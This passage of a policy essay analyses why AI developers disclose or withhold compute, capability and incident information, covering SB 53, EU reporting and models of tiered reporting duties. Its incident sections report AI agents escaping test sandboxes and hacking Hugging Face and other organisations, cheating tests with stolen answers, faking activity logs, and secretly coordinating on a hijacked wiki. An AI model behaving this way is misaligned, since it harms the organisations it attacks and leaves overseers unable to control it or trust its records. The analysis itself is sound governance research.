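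A company may also accept a lower line in exchange for lighter duties. In June, Anthropic published a policy framework that Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, described as a call for government authority to stop risky models. A draft bill based on the framework appeared in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), it would let the government block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. It would also override some state laws. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's bill was weaker than a rival bill and served the company's business interests.

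The dates help a little in distinguishing these motives. Anthropic recommended 10^25 in June but did not reveal until December that most of its 2026 models were under 10^26. Legislators therefore discussed the proposal for six months without knowing the fact that best supported it. A company that cared only about winning the argument would have published sooner. The most likely reason for the delay is that the fact also helped competitors, by showing them they could reach the frontier with less compute than they had assumed.

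### Whether one disclosure prompted the other

Kaplan's phrase "responding in kind" is fairly direct evidence that OpenAI's loss figures prompted Anthropic's. Other people had been pressing Anthropic in the meantime. In his post of 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures and quoted METR's Ajeya Cotra hoping that other companies would follow OpenAI. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing "More than Anthropic did!"

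This resembles the tipping point in the earlier example with three outcomes. While every leading developer kept its loss secret, nobody thought worse of Anthropic for doing the same. Once OpenAI published its loss, Anthropic's silence stood out, and Anthropic disclosed its own within 12 days, even though no law had changed.

But both companies were also responding to the same debate. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already published an essay calling for developers to slow down together, and Pachocki linked to it when he explained why he was publishing. Anthropic had also released other internal figures in September. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covered how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its compute between uses. So Anthropic was becoming more open before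 OpenAI's post, though without that post it might not have published its loss. The compute statement is harder to attribute to the post's influence, because Pachocki's proposal concerned loss.

Google is now the most useful company to watch. 机器之心 reports that people have called on it to publish too. If staying silent now harms developers, Google will probably publish soon, unless its curve is disappointing. If it stays silent for a year without being harmed, the exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic probably had more to do with their argument about pacing than with any general pressure to disclose.

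### The years of silence

Companies track both compute and loss throughout a training run, so ignorance can't explain why developers withheld these figures for so long. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish evaluations of their models' abilities and risks while withholding compute. If uncertainty about what developers know were the main cause, we would expect them to publish compute and withhold evaluations.

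The best evidence for competition comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic a month before Kaplan's post. Anthropic gave METR extensive access to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but kept the right to redact confidential information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk.

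Anthropic was therefore willing to show the evidence to an outside evaluator but not to its rivals, as we would expect if its concern was competition. If it had mainly feared bad publicity or regulation, it would have had more reason to object to METR's conclusions than to the details behind them. However, the stated reason comes from Anthropic itself, and only METR's staff can judge whether it fits what the company removed.

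Regulation explains the older silence less well, because OpenAI withheld GPT-4's compute before any government had set a compute threshold. Several companies then disclosed their compute for the first time in reports for the May 2024 edition of the index, five months after EU negotiators had agreed on a threshold of 10^25. If that threshold had deterred developers in general, disclosure should have fallen. But some of these companies, such as AI21 Labs, were far below the threshold, so their disclosures are little evidence of how companies just above it behave.

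OpenAI may also have had disappointing figures to hide. Mowshowitz notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. During that time many people wondered whether pretraining had stopped improving, and a nearly flat loss curve would have strengthened their doubts. OpenAI published the curve only after it had turned sharply downward. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, welcomed it as "rare transparency" and as evidence that the doubters were wrong. The timing fits Berger and Hann's finding that companies hide poor results from their own investors. That motive does not fully explain OpenAI's silence, however, because GPT-4.5 had a clearly better loss than its predecessors and OpenAI did not publish that figure when it released the model.

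Investors may have mattered to Anthropic as well. According to a 24/7 Wall St. headline in October, the company was considering a stock-market listing, and a firm that hopes to sell shares has a reason to show that its newest models are strong and cheap to train.

Both companies still limited what they disclosed. OpenAI measured its loss on private code, so a competitor can't run its own model on the same test. Anthropic gave an upper limit for most of its models rather than a figure for any one. In Verrecchia's terms, each found a disclosure with a low proprietary cost and a large enough reward. Revealing the exact compute of a leading model would have a higher proprietary cost, and neither company has published that figure for its newest models.

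The four companies in the index that sell mainly to other businesses earned, on average, about five times as many points as the rest for information on data, compute and other inputs. Selling to businesses may increase the reward for disclosure, because these customers can ask how a model was built before they sign a contract. Wan and colleagues suggest that the largest developers, which all scored near the middle, want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to aim for a high one.

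### Why outside estimates can't reveal bunching

Anthropic's statement gave researchers a rare chance to check their estimates of training compute, and it caused Nesov to make a large correction.

Nesov had estimated that the Opus 4 series used about 3×10^26 FLOP. After the disclosure he lowered his guess for the number of active parameters from 650 billion to 450 billion, and for the training text from 120 tokens per parameter to 60. The standard formula gives

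6 × (6.5×10^11) × (120 × 6.5×10^11) ≈ 3.0×10^26

6 × (4.5×10^11) × (60 × 4.5×10^11) ≈ 7.3×10^25

Two plausible changes reduced the estimate by a factor of four, which moved the models from above California's line to below it. Estimates for larger models are at least as uncertain. *my picture of the present in ai* estimates that Mythos is plausibly big enough to have used 10^27 FLOP, but Anthropic has not said whether training it took more or less than 10^26.

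Hardware estimates can also be wrong by a factor of two, even when an outsider knows exactly how many chips a company used and for how long. Older chips do about twice as many operations per second when they work with numbers in a shorter, less precise format, and the outsider may not know which format the company used.

A company's total spending is an even poorer guide to how much compute it used to train a model. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. If a chip with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second runs at 40 per cent of that speed and costs $2 an hour, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million, or 1.4 per cent of that quarter's spending. The rest could have gone on serving customers,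 running experiments or training a much larger model.

Errors of this size would hide even strong avoidance of a line. If we knew every model's compute, we could distinguish a 40 per cent excess just below the line from chance once we expected about 25 models there. But suppose we have only estimates, about two-thirds of which are within a factor of two of the truth. For a model that used 9×10^25 FLOP, the estimate would have only a 13 per cent chance of falling between 8×10^25 and 10^26, and a 44 per cent chance of falling above the 10^26 line. To detect the same excess, we would need to expect about 1,500 models in that range, far more than developers have trained.

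More estimates wouldn't solve the problem, because their errors aren't independent. Someone who overestimates how many tokens Anthropic uses per parameter will overestimate the training compute of every Claude model.

The disclosure could make models appear to bunch just below California's line when they don't. Nesov chose his new assumptions to bring the result below 10^26 because Anthropic had said that most of its models were. Other estimators will probably do the same, and those who still believe that a model was large will lower their estimates only as far as necessary. Their databases could then show a cluster of Claude models just under the line. Anthropic also said that many of its models used considerably less, which counts against deliberate bunching there, but only the actual figures for each model could settle the question.

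## What developers have revealed about dangerous capabilities and incidents

Developers may have left some dangerous capabilities and incidents unreported because they didn't know about them, whereas ignorance could not explain their silence about compute. A developer may have skipped a test, run a weak one, or failed to notice what a model did during testing.

### Late and missing documents

Google published the model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5 late. British lawmakers took up the delay because Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model.

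Because of Google's commitment, readers knew test results ought to exist, so staying silent could gain Google time but couldn't convince people for long that it had nothing to report. The delay would make sense if Google had released the model before finishing its tests or wanted to keep details from rivals a little longer. SB 53 can't be the reason, since it took effect only in January 2026. O'Melveny explains that the law now requires a report whenever a frontier developer deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A similar delay today could therefore be illegal.

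Meta did not publish a technical report for Llama 4. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that the company did publish a model card, with results from tests on cyberattacks, weapons and child safety. Meta also released the model's weights, so outsiders could run their own tests. A technical report would mainly have added an account of how Meta built the model, which is what competitors would most want to read. Competition therefore explains the omission better than a wish to hide danger.

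### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken this rule by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said it was the company's first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI's framework calls for safeguards against deception and sabotage by such models, and the Midas Project said the company did not appear to have put them in place.

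OpenAI denied any violation and called the wording of its framework ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had concluded from proxy tests and its own experts' judgement that the model lacked this ability, though it acknowledged having no definitive way to measure autonomy. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led the benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

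OpenAI was arguing that its model was less autonomous than critics believed, even though customers want a coding model that can work alone for hours. Jones's manufacturers had a similar reason to look weak while the government was reviewing their accounts. But OpenAI may have been right, since a model can do well on autonomy benchmarks and still lack the kind of autonomy the framework covers.

OpenAI could not get a conclusively bad result on autonomy because it had no definitive test for it. OpenAI had also written the rule it was accused of breaking. The California Assembly's analysis of SB 53 notes that the law sets no particular standards for developers' safety frameworks and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. A law that makes these promises binding gives developers a reason to keep them vague, since vague promises are harder to break.

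The state attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, and there is no sign of a public finding or penalty as of early December 2026.

### Models that change after their tests

A model card describes the model the developer tested, but customers may be using a different one. Developers often adjust a model after release, for example by retraining it, changing its hidden instructions or replacing the filter that blocks dangerous requests. Abraham and Bucknall call such a change a "silent update" if it materially affects users and the developer doesn't disclose it.

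An August 2026 study covers nine developers that offer their own models online, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and DeepSeek, and seven companies that host models, such as Amazon through its Bedrock service. One researcher scored the developers on 29 questions using public documents and ordinary access to the models, and another checked the evidence. The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8.

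| What the developer does | Developers, out of nine |
|---|---|
| Gives its models dated or numbered versions | 9 |
| Keeps public release notes | 8 |
| Publishes numerical safety results | 7 |
| Marks safety-relevant changes in its release notes | 2 |
| Names the exact version it tested | 1 (Anthropic, in part) |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the version in use is the tested one | 0 |

OpenAI's safety document for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking", but customers use versions identified by date, so an outsider can't tell which dated version produced the results. DeepSeek used one model name for ten successive releases over 19 months, although it recorded those changes publicly.

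Outsiders who rerun a benchmark to check a released model may be testing a different version from the one in the model card. They may also be breaking the developer's terms of service, because six of the nine developers either restrict benchmarking or have broad rules against competing uses that could cover it.

The study measures what outsiders can find out, not how often developers make silent updates or whether those updates make models more dangerous. But a silent update does make a bad result easier to hide. People may be fairly sure that a developer has tested a model it releases, but they don't know whether it has tested a silently updated version. In the model of uncertain information described earlier, that doubt lets developers with mediocre results stay silent along with those that have the worst.

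Rivalry could explain the limits on benchmarking, which mostly appear in rules about competing products. It explains less well why developers don't identify the tested version, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from a version number. Identifying versions is also technically feasible. The hosting company Replicate gives every version a unique code computed from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that nothing has changed. Perhaps developers don't do the same because few customers ask for it.

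### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a widely used platform for sharing AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model, which OpenAI said it had never intended to release, had escaped from an isolated environment while the company was testing their hacking ability.

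Hugging Face had detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI had also missed earlier warnings. A monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity on 27 June, but on-call staff decided not to stop the evaluation. About a month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet without permission. OpenAI disclosed these details in its technical report of 26 August, which Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes.

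At OpenAI, some employees had seen part of the problem weeks before the company understood what was happening. The disclosure models leave out this kind of partial knowledge, since in them a firm either has a piece of information or doesn't. Partial knowledge also makes it hard to say when a company has "discovered" an incident, which is when California's 15-day deadline starts.

### Why California did not require a report

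SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) compares the definition with what the public knew about the break-in that month.

| Reportable incident | Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No: nobody was hurt |
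| A catastrophic risk comes true, with more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage | No: the damage was far smaller |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No: nobody was hurt, even if OpenAI lost control |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | Disputed |

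On deception, Arnold and Llerena noted that the models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but it was not yet clear whether the models had tried to conceal this. Mission Local reports that evidence of concealment emerged in late August, when METR found that agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

KQED interpreted the exception for tests as covering OpenAI's evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, because the evaluation was meant to measure hacking in a controlled setting and, as far as they knew, was not designed to provoke an attack on a real company. They thought the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, would be the hardest to meet. An attack that injured nobody and did limited financial damage is far less severe than a disaster with 50 victims.

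Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators on 10 August that the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold. He did not say which condition it failed, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). His office later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. METR published its evidence about the logs roughly two weeks after Snow spoke, so the case for deception is stronger now than it was at the hearing.

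A developer has to judge for itself whether a model's behaviour counts as deception and whether it shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Most of the evidence is in the developer's own records, and outsiders cannot easily challenge its decision not to report.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that no company had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Mission Local takes this to mean the thresholds for reporting an incident, but she may have meant the compute and revenue thresholds that determine which companies the law covers. When she asked Snow whether his office had received any reports through its new portal, he replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents. The reports are confidential and developers don't have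 to publish their compute, so even the legislator responsible for overseeing the law couldn't tell whether a silent company was breaking the law, had nothing to report or wasn't covered.

### The report to Brussels

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the AI Act required this report, though the Act may not cover future incidents. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Act did not require it, because it exempts testing before a model reaches the market. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, OpenAI said it had never released the model chiefly responsible.

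So OpenAI had at least an arguable case for not reporting, but it had little to gain from staying silent. A confidential report would give nothing to rivals, and the public already knew about the break-in. Silence could also have led to a dispute with a regulator that was about to gain its enforcement powers. This is some evidence that a regulator with real powers can obtain information even when the legal duty is uncertain. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had reported something nobody else knew about.

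### Why OpenAI went public

OpenAI probably expected others to find out. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was examining its own records. If it had traced the attack to OpenAI first, people would have asked why OpenAI had said nothing.

However, OpenAI had disclosed a separate incident the day before, in which a pre-release model escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026)). No company had publicly complained about that incident, although other people could have found the post. OpenAI also said it was publishing early findings to help defenders understand what AI models could now do. That reason is believable because the models had found a previously unknown flaw in another company's software, which that company had to fix.

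Hugging Face's chief executive praised OpenAI for its cooperation, but the disclosure also drew legal scrutiny. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI, others asked it to preserve documents, and California's attorney general announced an investigation. Arnold and Llerena warn that under a mostly voluntary system, companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that don't. This scrutiny resembles the political cost that Watts and Zimmerman described, and a company can face it without crossing any legal threshold.

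As the rivalry explanation predicts for incidents, competition gave OpenAI little reason to stay silent.

### What OpenAI let outsiders examine

OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research investigate what its models had done. It limited them to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had seen signs of trouble in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how extensive its security failures were, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that they also depended on OpenAI for about $400,000 of free credits to use its models.

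Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's October assessment to keep information from competitors. OpenAI ruled out questions about its own conduct, and the answers would interest an attorney general more than a competitor. Legal and political risk therefore explains OpenAI's limits better than competition does.

OpenAI disclosed some of its mistakes by describing the missed warnings in its technical report. But it kept outsiders away from the subject, so its own account of its failures was the only detailed one.

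### Other developers check their records

After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests for similar behaviour. According to Faegre Drinker, Anthropic reported on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organizations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the California hearing that an outside company running the tests had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet, so they had not escaped from a closed environment. Meta also disclosed that its models had hacked real systems during testing.

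Anthropic apparently didn't know about these break-ins until it looked. No American law seems to have required it to report them, so it could search without committing to publish the results. This partly fits Polinsky and Shavell's argument that firms investigate more when disclosure is voluntary. But the firms in their argument keep bad results to themselves, and Anthropic published its own. It had also notified the organizations concerned, so it could no longer count on secrecy.

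Guru also said that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53's incident rules cover only frontier models, so they would not have applied to that model even if it had caused serious harm.

KQED pointed out in July that silence from other developers, including Google DeepMind and xAI, didn't mean that they had had no such incidents. The chance that a silent developer has had none depends heavily on how many tests it has run. Anthropic found three cases in 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. If cases occurred independently at the same rate elsewhere, a developer with 20,000 runs would have roughly a 65 per cent chance of having had none, but one with 141,000 runs would have only about a 5 per cent chance. Real cases are less independent, because one mistake in setting up a test can affect many runs. Still, a large developer that has reported no cases more likely hasn't looked for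 them or hasn't disclosed them, whereas a small one may well have had none.

### The incident OpenAI did not announce

OpenAI was much less open about another incident. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it for about two months to exchange tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters reported it on 4 September. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board*). OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. In its statement, the company said that the industry lacked a standard for disclosing such events, but did not say when it had learned of this one.

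Hugging Face had announced its break-in, whereas nobody had publicly complained about the wiki before outside researchers discovered what had happened. This suggests that OpenAI discloses an incident when it expects others to reveal it. But the wiki incident was also much less serious. Nothing was stolen and nobody has shown any measurable harm, so OpenAI may have seen no need to announce it.

The timing makes the innocent explanation less convincing. If the employees' account is right, OpenAI was keeping quiet in August, while state officials were investigating the Hugging Face break-in and just after OpenAI had seen how much attention a disclosure could bring. Two members of Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had also asked whether the company knew of similar cases. Ryan says OpenAI refused to answer.

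Grossman's skeptical buyer would have taken that refusal as a yes. OpenAI also said in its public update on 28 July that it had found no other activity "at the level of severity or scale" of the break-in. Because this ruled out only comparable incidents, the buyer would have inferred that there were less serious ones. That inference would have been correct, but it would not have told Ryan and Casar what had happened.

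OpenAI most likely kept quiet about the wiki to avoid bad publicity and more investigations. Competition can't explain the silence, because rivals had nothing to copy, and if the employees were telling the truth, OpenAI knew about the wiki. The company eventually sent an incident report to the European Commission, which would not say when it received the report.

### Announcing danger

Developers also publicize dangers voluntarily. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its unreleased model Astra had reached the "critical" threshold in its safety framework and could be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. OpenAI later reported that Astra's written reasoning revealed substantially less about possible misbehaviour.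 At the California hearing, Guru volunteered that Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found and exploited unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

Precaution is part of the explanation. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company that only wanted attention could have got it with less expense and delay. The finding about Astra's reasoning also has no obvious commercial value, since it means the model will be harder to supervise.

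But an announcement about hacking ability is also good marketing. A model that can find flaws for an attacker can also find them for a company that wants to fix them, so a "critical" rating makes the model more attractive to such companies. Both OpenAI and Anthropic sell their models for this purpose. At the same hearing, OpenAI's representative described a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its more advanced cyber capabilities.

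Comparing cyber ratings with ratings for biological weapons would be a better test of the marketing explanation. Few customers want help with anything close to a biological weapon, so a developer has much less to gain from announcing that its model can provide it. If developers publicize dangerous cyber abilities readily and biological ones reluctantly, marketing probably matters a great deal. If they publicize both equally, precaution becomes a more likely explanation.

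Others would probably have discovered these abilities anyway. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of Mythos Preview, and customers with access to a model can test its hacking skills. A developer that discloses the danger first gives up little secrecy and looks more responsible than one that waits for somebody else to disclose it.

The Astra announcement is consistent with the regulatory explanation, because in the earlier three-outcome example the most capable developers disclose even when many others over the line are silent. A company with a less impressive model, only slightly over its own danger threshold, would be a harder test because it would have to accept the extra safeguards without being able to advertise the best model on the market.

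OpenAI may also have wanted rules that would burden its competitors. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to adopt stronger security. It had lobbied against the law a year earlier, when Lehane (2025) urged Governor Gavin Newsom to accept other frameworks as compliance with state law in *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the new requirements would raise costs for smaller developers and could protect OpenAI from competition. OpenAI itself had warned Newsom in 2025 that large firms could absorb the cost of regulation but young companies often could not.

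That motive alone can't explain why OpenAI changed its mind, because the company could have burdened its rivals by supporting the law in 2025. The break-in better explains the timing. It left OpenAI under investigation and in need of goodwill, and it had already led the company to start paying for the kind of controls it now wanted the law to require.

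## Choosing the trigger and the audience of a disclosure duty

Lawmakers who want more capability information have to decide what triggers a duty to report and who receives the report. The trigger determines what a developer gains by hiding a fact or never learning it. How much the report hurts the developer depends on who receives it, because customers, rivals and regulators use the same fact differently.

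### Compute lines and capability tests

Developers know how much compute they use, so a compute line leaves them little room to claim ignorance. But the legal total depends on what counts. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, lists questions that a law would have to settle. For example, training runs often fail and restart from an earlier saved copy, and the law must say whether the repeated work counts. If a developer has to repeat 2.5×10^25 FLOP of an 8×10^25 FLOP run, the total is 1.05×10^26 with the repeated work and 8×10^25 without it, so whether the run crosses a line at 10^26 depends on the rule. It's even harder to say what counts as training if a model keeps learning after release.

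Different states could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be over the line in some states but not others. Ball and Ramakrishnan expect companies to exploit the rules to stay just below a line, and regulators to respond with burdensome investigations that add little to safety.

A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability, which is closer to what regulators care about. But a developer would then have a reason not to look for such abilities, because finding one would make it subject to the law. Ball and Ramakrishnan call such incentives "quite perverse", because the public relies on developers for much of what it knows about these risks. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure, and experts disagree about which results should cause alarm. This trigger doesn't suit a law meant to gather early evidence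 of danger, because the law would apply only after that evidence had been found.

### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate large developers rather than large models. Their illustrative rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. A company that spends several billion is covered whatever it reveals about a particular model. Admitting that a model is powerful therefore brings it no new duties, so it loses most of its regulatory reason to withhold that information.

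Such a law also wouldn't have to define what counts as a new model. It could require the company to report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities in the models it is training, storing or deploying, and to disclose major decisions between reports. These reports would cover unreleased models and many of the silent updates that model cards miss.

A company might try to avoid the disclosure duty by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already look through such arrangements. In banking law, for example, they check whether one owner controls several firms. An attempt would also be conspicuous because so few companies are at the frontier.

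A smaller company with a dangerous model is the harder problem. At the prices assumed earlier, a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, so a company could afford several a year and stay under $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and say they don't have a very good answer for those models.

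California and New York combine the two approaches by applying their heaviest duties only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and have more than $500 million in revenue. Revenue is easy to check, but it is a poor measure of a company that hasn't started selling. A startup that raised $5 billion and spent it all on an unreleased model would have no revenue, so it would escape those duties, though a spending test would cover it.

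### What matters to investors

Listed American companies already have to disclose certain *material* facts, meaning facts that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O’Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes basing AI reporting on this standard instead of on "arbitrary technical thresholds". Companies would report a material AI incident to investors within four business days, as they have had to for cyberattacks since 2023, and describe their AI risks and governance every year.

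This trigger has no number for a developer to stay below, but the company decides what is material. Materiality depends on an event's probability and size. A 1 per cent chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $10 million, which is serious for a company with $50 million in revenue and trivial for one with $100 billion. The largest developers could therefore withhold incidents that a startup would have to report. Harm to other people counts only if investors would care about it. OpenAI's agents stole nothing when they took over the German wiki, so that incident might not have qualified.

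Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related filings that public companies made between November 2022 and September 2025 to announce particular events. Almost all concerned commercial matters, such as partnerships and financial results. We would expect this if companies volunteer good news, but we can't infer from it how they would respond to a specific duty to report AI incidents.

Such a duty would also have missed OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, because both were private companies when the proposal appeared in October 2025. Since 2012, a company has been able to have up to 2,000 registered shareholders before it must report publicly, up from 500, and an investment vehicle that pools many people's money counts as one shareholder. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse these changes.

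| Trigger | What a developer might hide or avoid | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The compute figure, or the last part of a training run | Capable models that were cheap to train |
| Capability test | Alarming results, or the test itself | Abilities nobody tested for |
| Developer's spending | Spending, by dividing the company | Dangerous models from smaller companies |
| Financial materiality | Incidents it can call unimportant to investors | Private companies and harm to outsiders |

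Of the four, a spending test gives developers the least reason to withhold information about individual models. It works best for companies far above the line. A company that expects to spend $1.05 billion, just over the line, has a reason to trim its budget, just as a company planning a 1.05×10^25 FLOP training run has a reason to trim its compute under the European rule.

### Declaring that a model is below the line

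Regulators normally receive no filing from a developer below a line or from one secretly above it. A law could distinguish the two by requiring every company that might plausibly be over the line to declare which side it is on. The EU, California and New York don't require this. New York comes closest, because large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement, and the New York State Senate's text of the law covers both missing and false filings. But a company that considers itself below the line files nothing, so the state has to find out whether the company is wrong.

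If every such company had to declare whether it was over the line, a developer over it would have to admit it, lie, or fail to file. An official can notice a missing declaration without knowing anything about the model, and can prove a lie with a single document from the company's records. The duty to declare would need its own trigger, based on something outsiders can see, such as spending or the number of chips a company owns or rents.

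The earlier example shows what a confidential declaration to the regulator could achieve. Developers' capability ranged from 0 to 100, proving it publicly cost 8, and regulation cost developers at or above the line of 60 another 36. In the equilibrium with the most silence, buyers paid 40 for a silent developer's model, and 72 developers out of 100 were silent, including 24 over the line. Now suppose every developer truthfully declares which side of the line it is on. Those over the line then pay the 36 whether or not they disclose publicly, so they all do better by disclosing. The price of a silent developer's model, s, falls to 8, and only developers below 16 stay silent, as they would without regulation.

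A regulator could get the same result by treating every silent developer as over the line, but it would be acting on suspicion rather than on the evidence a declaration provides.

Some developers would still lie or fail to file, most likely those only slightly over. Franke and Simons (2023), in *Enforcement and disclosure*, model a rule under which firms worth less than a threshold must disclose, and the authorities are more likely to catch a silent firm the further it is below. (For an AI developer, the duty falls on the firms above the line, but the reasoning is the same.) If A is the threshold, q the strength of detection and ρ the penalty as a multiple of the firm's gain, informed firms comply only below

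A × (1 − 1 / [(1 + ρ) × q]).

With a penalty equal to the gain (ρ = 1) and the strongest detection the model allows (q = 1), this is A/2. Informed firms in the half of the regulated range closest to the threshold break the law and stay silent.

### Splitting one duty into steps

A law can also reduce the reward for silence by introducing its duties gradually. Suppose the regulatory cost of 36 is split in two, with 18 starting at a capability of 60 and another 18 at 80. A developer over the line now stays silent only if its capability is

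- from 60 up to s + 26, which requires s to be above 34;
- from 80 up to s + 44, which requires s to be above 36.

If s is 34 or less, nobody over the line is silent, and the only equilibrium is s = 8. To see why a higher price can't last, suppose buyers start by paying 40.

| Regulatory cost | Who is silent when buyers pay 40 | What their models are worth on average |
|---|---|---|
| 36 from a capability of 60 | Below 48, and from 60 to 84 | 40 |
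| 18 from 60, and another 18 from 80 | Below 48, from 60 to 66, and from 80 to 84 | 32 |

With a single step, the silent developers are worth what buyers pay, so they can stay silent. With two steps, they are worth only 32, so the price falls to 32. At that price every developer over the line discloses, and the price falls again, to 8. The same happens from any other starting price above 34, because the silent developers are always worth less than buyers pay. The equilibria at 20 and 40 disappear, and no developer over the line stays silent.

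The difference comes from the smaller first step. A developer at 60 that discloses now keeps 34 instead of 16, so it needs a much higher payoff from silence to choose it. Weak developers can get a good payoff from silence only if enough strong developers also stay silent, and with two steps too few strong developers do.

However, developers between 60 and 80 now have only half the duties they had before, which might be too little if their models are dangerous. Starting the whole cost of 36 at 80 would also remove the silent equilibria, but then developers between 60 and 80 would have no duties. The steps also have to be small. If each cost 24, there would be a second equilibrium in which every developer over the line was silent.

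The example also assumes that buyers know nothing about a silent developer. If customers' own tests have narrowed a model's capability to a range of 10 points, even a step of 18 keeps its developer silent. Steps are therefore likely to do less to encourage disclosure of training compute, which most customers don't ask about, than of capabilities that help sell the model.

Two lines also give developers two places to bunch, but less reason to bunch at either. Under the single duty, a developer at 61 that discloses would gain 34 by reducing its capability to 59. With two lines, it would gain 16, as would a developer that reduced its capability from 81 to 79.

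Existing laws have some steps, such as California's lighter duties for developers below its revenue line. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, note that EU providers below the systemic-risk class must keep their models' evaluation results and hand them over on request. Pistillo and Stix propose finer steps for dangerous capabilities. Developers would jointly identify the early signs of each capability and sort them into zones leading up to a "red line". They would report each sign to a government AI safety institute when they first found it. The institute would protect the information more strictly as a model got closer to the red line.

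Small steps should reduce the downside of filing each report. But a developer that doesn't test has no early signs to report, so the zones would work only if developers also face some pressure to test.

### Reporting to the regulator in confidence

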